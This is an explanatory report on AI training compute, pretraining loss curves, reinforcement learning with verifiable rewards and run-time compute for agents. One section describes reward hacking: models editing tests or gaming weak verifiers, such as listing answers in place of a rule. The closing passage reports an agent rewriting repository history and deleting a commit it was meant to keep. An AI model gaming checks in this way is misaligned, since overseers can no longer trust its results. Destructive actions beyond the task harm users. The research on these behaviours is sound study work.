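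In a last test, the researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with about a trillion. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. V3 and R1 share the same pretraining, so the jump between them did not come from additional pretraining compute.

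Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than repairing software. The task has only one correct plan, and the scoring for the longest error-free run gave no credit to a model that noticed a mistake and corrected it. Sinha and colleagues regard success at the task as necessary but not sufficient for long work. They compared models of different sizes but did not vary the amount of training text, which also determines training compute. The experiment does show that larger models execute better even where their size adds no useful knowledge, and that self-conditioning persists in them.

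### How much compute do developers use now?

Spending on compute is still growing very fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

Those figures cover everything a company does with its chips, not just individual training runs, whose size developers usually keep secret. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, but too little is public about the compute used in later stages of training to estimate a trend.

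In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many had used considerably less. Outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. McCandlish made the same statement on social media and attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

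A Claude model just under that limit would have used about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Over six years, that is growth of at most 2.6 times a year, well below the growth in Anthropic's spending.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ and the statement would still be true. The post reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay under the limit by leaving later training out of the count. The figure may not apply to other companies, because McCandlish said that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

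### Where a lab's compute goes

If single training runs are fairly modest in cost, most of the money must go elsewhere. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

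A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $140 million, or less than 2% of that half-year's bill. This assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and costs about $2 an hour, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Ten such runs would cost about 16% of the bill.

Experiments use much of the remaining compute. Researchers test a new architecture or data mix on many small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and project the curve to full size before committing to a large run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, also lists synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the uses that keep compute important. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. More compute can therefore produce better agents even if the final run is no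 larger, because researchers can use it to find better ways to train.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, it attributed about 12% of this compute to research done by AI systems and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week may not be typical, since a large training run can temporarily occupy many of a company's chips.

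### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, leading developers rarely published their pretraining losses, which give competitors a good idea of a developer's progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, broke with this practice on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as part of a proposal for shared limits on development. Kaplan's article, a reply to Pachocki's, included Anthropic's curve.

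OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability assigned to the right token rose from about 40% to 47% between those two models.

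Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the acceleration was much milder. It fell by 0.034 in the two years to February 2025 and by 0.054 in the next 21 months, counting an unreleased model from November 2026.

Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude's losses, between 0.2 and 0.3, are far lower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. The companies also used different test data.

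Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Part of this flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and packing more text into each token raises the loss per token, which could have hidden an improvement. The test sample was also small. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the shape, and it would be odd if they did, given how much else changed over the same period. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

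机器之心 gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
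| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little. The gains within each company are clearer. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss. Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

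GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, had a clearly lower loss and scored 10 points higher. OpenAI got more than twice that gain in o3 by changing what came after pretraining. This comparison of the two routes is rough, because GPT-4.5 was also trained further after pretraining. In 2026, loss and capability improved together at both companies, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the newest models' ability comes from pretraining.

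## How did reinforcement learning teach models to act?

GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same pretraining loss, and the main thing OpenAI added between them was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers first used it on mathematics and programming problems, then applied nearly the same procedure to agents.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and as the model spent longer on each problem. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one wasn't working, which AutoGPT could rarely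 do.

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples. An answer earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in passages where the model reconsidered its work.

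R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek therefore started by fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning.

### One step of training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. Leaving aside the reward for format, one step of R1-Zero's training worked as follows:

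1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, which is 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each answer with the other answers to the same question and calculates its *advantage*:

   A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

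4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

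An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do and measures each answer against that prediction. GRPO instead measures each answer against the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

Two safeguards keep the training steps small. The first compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 28% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit. The second is a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, although many developers now leave it out.

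### Why the starting model matters

GRPO learns nothing from a question if all the answers are wrong, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model succeeds one time in a thousand, it has a 1.6% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 16 attempts. With 32 such questions in each training step, a correct answer would turn up about once every two steps, and the rest of the computation would be wasted. If the model succeeds one time in five, the chance is 97%, so almost every question contributes to training.

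The untrained networks of 2018 had less than one chance in 10²⁰ of earning a reward on the airline's search page, far below even the first of these cases. Pretraining raised models' chances of earning a reward enough for reinforcement learning to work. The two drivers are hard to separate because better pretraining also makes the later training more productive.

Questions that are too easy don't help either, since sixteen correct answers also have advantages of zero. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they stopped using questions the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, its developers keep needing harder tasks.

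### From one answer to a long run

The same algorithm can train an agent, with a whole trajectory in place of a single answer, but several things change.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, which are its actions and reasoning. The trajectory also contains error messages and file contents, but the training procedure leaves these out of the update because including them would teach the model to predict logs.

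The attempts also take much longer. In the training runs reported in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model spent about five and a half minutes generating text in an average attempt at fixing a bug. An attempt at writing a whole repository from a description took 29 minutes, and the final tests took another five. Agents can work for hours on the longest tasks. If every chip waits for the slowest attempt in a group, most of them sit idle, so developers often let some chips keep producing attempts while others update the model. Khatri and colleagues found that a version of this approach reached about the same final performance with much less compute.

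Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 environments at once, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

The hardest change is that the reward arrives only at the end. If the tests pass after 50 steps, all 50 get the same positive advantage, including the ones in which the agent searched the wrong folder. If the tests fail, the step that correctly located the bug is penalised with the rest. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. The errors tend to average out because useful steps occur more often in successful runs, but this takes many attempts.

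### An open experiment with a coding agent

Leading companies rarely describe how they train their agents. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of a smaller effort at the cloud company Nebius. The team started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and gave it a harness with shell commands, an editor and search tools. They kept 7,249 tasks from a public collection of 21,336 based on real GitHub issues, leaving out those with unclear descriptions or tests that gave inconsistent results.

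The untrained model often got the format of its commands wrong. The researchers had it attempt each task ten times, kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on those. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using ten attempts per task in each round. A run earned 1 if its final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not, with a deduction for taking too many steps. The context window was 65,000 tokens in the first stage. For the second stage, the researchers doubled both the context window and the maximum number of steps, and removed the tasks that had become easy and those the agent had never solved.

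They tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, and on newer tasks from May 2025 that were not in the training data:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, best of ten attempts | May 2025 tasks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% |
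| After first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| After second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% |

The second column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts passed. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the success rate of a single attempt, though the agent had no stronger model to learn from. The final agent did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which has more than nine times as many parameters. The second stage helped on SWE-bench Verified but not on the newer tasks, where the small decline is within the margin of error. Such scores are now modest, since Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on the same benchmark.

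Two of the problems the team ran into show how delicate this kind of training is. In many of the runs that overflowed the context window, the agent had got stuck repeating itself. Discarding such runs as noise is common, but it meant the agent received no penalty for looping and could do it more often. Midway through training, the team upgraded the software that generated the runs, and the new version began excluding unlikely tokens without warning. Scores rose at first, then fell within five to ten rounds because the training procedure was using the wrong probabilities. They recovered after the team turned this filter off.

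### Giving credit for individual steps

Cui and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent tried to solve the credit problem by measuring progress during the run. Their system copies each of the agent's edits to a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working in the first. It scores the work by how many of the failing tests now pass, with a penalty for breaking others and a small bonus for having opened the relevant files. The reward for each step is the change in this score. An agent that breaks something and then repairs it gains nothing overall, so it can't build up rewards by repeating the cycle.

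The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways, using the same tasks and harness. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 53.6% of the tasks before this training, 58.2% after GRPO with a reward only at the end of each run, and 63.8% with credit for individual steps. End-only rewards also lengthened the average run from 80 steps to 114, compared with 82 for the agent trained with step-level credit. The researchers built the competing versions themselves and reported the best checkpoint of each, so the margins may be overstated. Still, removing only the step-level credit from their method lowered the score by 4.4 points, which suggests that a reward only at the end leaves much of the information in each run unused.

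### How far does more reinforcement learning compute go?

Developers can predict the loss of a large pretraining run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues looked for something similar in reinforcement learning and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

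R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the researchers' best recipe, B was about 2, so a model trained with it gets 20% of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

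When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. Short trials can mislead because some methods are ahead early on but have a lower ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Other choices mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Starting with a larger model also made a big difference. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

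These results come from single answers to problems similar to the training problems, and Khatri and colleagues left multi-step agents to future work. The S-curve also may not fit every case. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and found that how well the fits predicted later progress depended on the training data and the type of test.

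### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford doubts that reinforcement learning can keep delivering gains at this rate. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that either passes or fails provides at most one bit, however long it is. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token chain of thought, and at most 0.000001 for a million-token agent run.

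On average, a pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At one success in a thousand, it carries about 0.01 bits. At a 99% success rate it carries about 0.08 bits, so making a model that already does well highly reliable also takes many attempts.

A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares OpenAI's published results. Ord concludes that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute at run time. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, extends the estimate to the jumps between GPT generations. Each jump took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and Ord estimates that an equivalent gain would require a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

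Developers could manage the first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started with very little. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Using ten times as much would raise total training compute by only about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

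Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls Ord's framing useful but the data on scaling limited. It also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument about bits. The number of bits limits how much a model can learn, but doesn't measure how useful that information is. Learning whether its code works helps an agent more than learning the exact wording of a forum comment. Developers can also get more than one bit from a run by scoring partial success, and Cui and colleagues have since shown that this helps.

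Ord argues that reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills very well, although its gains don't spread to other areas as those from pretraining do. The evidence so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, so the checks on their correctness supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte. This training raised the 670-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The checks probably mainly helped the model make better use of what it had learned in pretraining, since they seem to have supplied too little information to teach it mathematics from scratch.

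### New abilities, or more dependable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they came from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

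A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that the second problem needs, so the second rate falls to zero. The average for a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model is expected to solve 96% of the problems and the trained model only half.

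Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest solvable questions in one set, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised in early 2025, made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce and did not add new kinds. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, seemed to add new kinds of reasoning. They suggested that reinforcement learning might also do so with longer training or many rounds of interaction with an environment.

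Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on most mathematics tests but the opposite on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. After training on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 34% to 51%. The researchers also classified the strategies in 3,840 of the trained model's answers. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have used those strategies in a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting the odds among existing strategies can alone widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts.

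*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of that question, though a small one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that person's nationality. Each version of the model had 64 attempts at each of 100 of these questions. The base model solved 77 of them at least once, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions, solved 73.

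These numbers are too small to prove Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the reverse happened once, a split that would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The researchers' own analysis also found that training had mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used, and that the improvement came from how it combined the information it found.

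Most of this evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning makes existing skills more dependable. For agents, however, the distinction between more dependable skills and new ones matters less. Because errors compound, more dependable steps can let an agent complete long tasks that it almost never completed before. Users would reasonably call that a new ability, even if the base model could already perform every step. In the Nebius experiment, the trained agent solved more tasks in one attempt than the original model did in ten.

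### How imperfect checks lead to reward hacking

Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that passes the check more common, even if the developers didn't want it. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts at a hard programming task, 15 fail honestly and one passes by editing the tests. That attempt gets the full advantage of +3.87. The model is then more likely to edit the tests, so more attempts do it and training reinforces it again. The reward keeps rising, while the share of tasks the model solves can fall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this pattern mathematically.

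A model can exploit a check without tampering with anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple program checked whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the example. Some models just listed the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The list passes, although it contains no rule and would be useless for a new train.

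The researchers caught these answers by renaming every train and checking again, because a real rule still works after the change but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 and other models trained with verifiable rewards took this shortcut on some tasks, more often on harder ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini took it more often as reasoning effort increased, from 0 times at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

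Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues trained two identical copies of a model and changed only the check. The gap between apparent and real success appeared partway through training and kept widening with the simple check, but stayed near zero with the stricter check, which renamed the trains. This is good evidence that the simple check caused the behaviour, although the experiment covered only one kind of puzzle.

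Some errors in a check do more harm than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares checks that wrongly accept bad answers with checks that wrongly reject good ones, using models with 4 billion parameters. As the errors grew, the damage from wrongly accepting increased 2.3 times as steeply. Rejecting good answers slows learning, while accepting bad ones rewards the model for repeating them. The habit can also spread between tasks, because the same parameters produce the model's behaviour on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this sharing can suppress hacking as well as amplify it.

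DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges. R1's general helpfulness couldn't be checked with a simple rule, so DeepSeek used a neural network to judge it, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Cui and colleagues blocked their agent from changing the protected test files and penalised it for trying. This prevents the most obvious trick, but an agent can still write code that passes those particular tests and fails on everything else. Renaming the trains exposes a false rule in one step, but few real software tasks have such an easy second check.

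## What does extra computation at run time buy?

Reinforcement learning trained models to make good use of a long chain of thought, but the extra tokens cost money on every task. Users can spend more at run time by letting one agent think and work for longer, or by running several attempts in parallel and choosing one. Longer thinking helps most on problems where many steps depend on earlier ones, while parallel attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

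### Thinking for longer

A language model does about the same amount of work for every token it produces. Its network has a fixed number of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and after the last layer the model has to pick a token. A calculation with too many dependent steps can't be done in one pass. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the next pass can start from there. To work out ((7 × 8) − 19) × 6, it can write 56, then 37, then 222, doing one easy operation at a time. Most models could solve this example without writing out the steps, but the same method works for tasks that take hundreds of operations, such as following a variable through a long program.

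Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times as much computation to write as an answer of ten tokens.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of longer reasoning in *s1* (2025). Whenever their 32-billion-parameter model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" to make it continue. With more thinking tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off after about six such extensions. The gain amounts to two of the exam's 30 questions. OpenAI's curve for o1 rose much further, but on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much reasoning as the last.

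Agents can also think between tool calls, for instance to work out what an error message implies before they edit anything. Most developers now offer an *effort* setting, with levels from "low" to "max", that controls how much a model does this. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same label can refer to quite different mechanisms. Qwen3 stops reasoning when it reaches a budget, whereas Kimi K3's training penalised runs that went over budget.

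Higher effort can change what an agent does as well as how long it thinks. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents took almost the same number of turns at every effort level but wrote more per turn at higher effort. On SWE-bench Verified, they took more turns as effort increased. The extra turns give an agent more chances to find a bug, but they can also waste money.

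### Many attempts, one answer

If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 94%, by the formula used above for groups of training answers, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But a user who picks one of the eight at random still gets a correct result 30% of the time. Almost all the benefit depends on the *verifier*, the test, program or person that chooses among the attempts.

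Even a fairly accurate verifier can lose much of the gain from extra attempts. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, and a set of tests passes all of these but also passes 20% of the incorrect ones. The tests then accept 44% of all attempts, made up of the 30% that are correct and 14% that are incorrect. A user who takes any accepted solution gets a correct one about 68% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't raise that figure.

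Real attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, as METR found with GPT-5. If the Nebius agent had had a 39% chance of solving each SWE-bench Verified task on every attempt, it would have solved more than 99% of the tasks within ten attempts, instead of 58.4%.

#### Voting and scoring

The simplest way to choose is *majority voting*, in which the harness returns the most common final answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single answer per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Voting needs no separate verifier, but it fails if the model tends to make one particular mistake. If 30% of the answers are right and 40% share the same wrong result, extra votes only make the wrong result more likely to win. Voting is also awkward for coding agents, because two correct repairs of a program are rarely identical text.

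WebGPT's method of scoring every answer and keeping the best is called *best-of-n* sampling. OpenAI raised o1's AIME result to 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers. Software can be scored by running tests, but a written report usually has to be scored by another model. Some harnesses select among options at every step instead of once at the end. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein describes harnesses at METR in which the model proposes several actions, reviews them and selects the best.

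#### One long run or several short ones?

With a fixed budget, more attempts mean less time for each. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this trade-off on tasks where agents speed up the software that runs and trains AI models. An agent got one run of T hours, two independent runs of T/2 hours, or four of T/4 hours, and the researchers kept the best result from the shorter runs. The single long run won nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems, even though a program could measure the speed and so made it easy to choose the best short run.

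On the smallest tasks, which involved individual operations on a graphics chip, four short runs did about as well as the long one, reaching 102.6% of its performance. A small task probably needs one good idea, and four fresh starts offer more chances to find it. Work on a whole system builds on earlier findings, which an agent loses if it starts again. The better approach also depended on the model, as OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on three.

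#### Teams of agents

A team of agents can divide a task instead of repeating it. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent splits a research question into parts, several sub-agents search the web at the same time, and the lead agent combines their findings. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

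Such teams of agents use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related browsing benchmark, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, with separate context windows as a way to do so. The approach suits questions that split into independent searches, such as finding the board members of many companies. Anthropic thought most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on separately.

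### What do agents gain from a larger budget?

METR published a chart with its evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the time horizon of several agents against the cost of the tokens they could use on each task. According to Ord's reading in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 45 minutes with a budget of about $10 and two hours with about $240, which is 2.7 times the horizon for 24 times the money. All the agents on the chart eventually reached a plateau, while the line for human workers kept rising, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one.

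More recently, *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, found that raising the effort setting increased reasoning tokens by up to 56.9 times and turns by up to 3.8 times. The models whose reasoning grew most also improved most. But a better model can achieve a similar pass rate with far less reasoning. Astra 6.2 at low effort passed 55.1% of the time with an average of six reasoning tokens per run, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3% of the time with 41,299. The agent's cost per successful run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for Astra 6 at maximum effort.

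The size of the budget can also change which model looks best. In *Infrathon*, Astra led when agents had used a quarter of their time, with an average ranking score of 84.0 against 79.2 for Claude. At the halfway point, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models did not change after that.

Low effort doesn't always use the fewest tokens per solved task. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) divided all the tokens an agent produced, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved. In the harder of two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. It failed more often at low effort, which raised the number of tokens per solved task.

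Turning reasoning off can have a similar effect. On one group of easy tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The extra calls made the runs without reasoning 4.58 times as expensive.

### When more effort does not help

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested three Claude models with reasoning off and at high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort, across several benchmarks and harnesses. More effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that more reasoning will help, though the result doesn't show that it usually does harm, since the count includes any ties and the models date from 2025.

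Sun and colleagues compared the results of eight models from 2026 task by task, changing only the effort level and keeping the prompts and harness fixed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" effort let it solve five tasks it had failed, but it failed eight it had solved. Most of these eight failures were probably due to chance. Each model ran each agentic task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. Still, a user who pays for one run at high effort can fail to solve a task that a cheaper run would have solved.

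The higher-effort runs included more checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort levels, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks did not change the result in either group. Extra thoroughness did harm in one case, where the task was to remove sensitive data from a code repository. GLM-5.2 at maximum effort also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved change) that it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort run passed.

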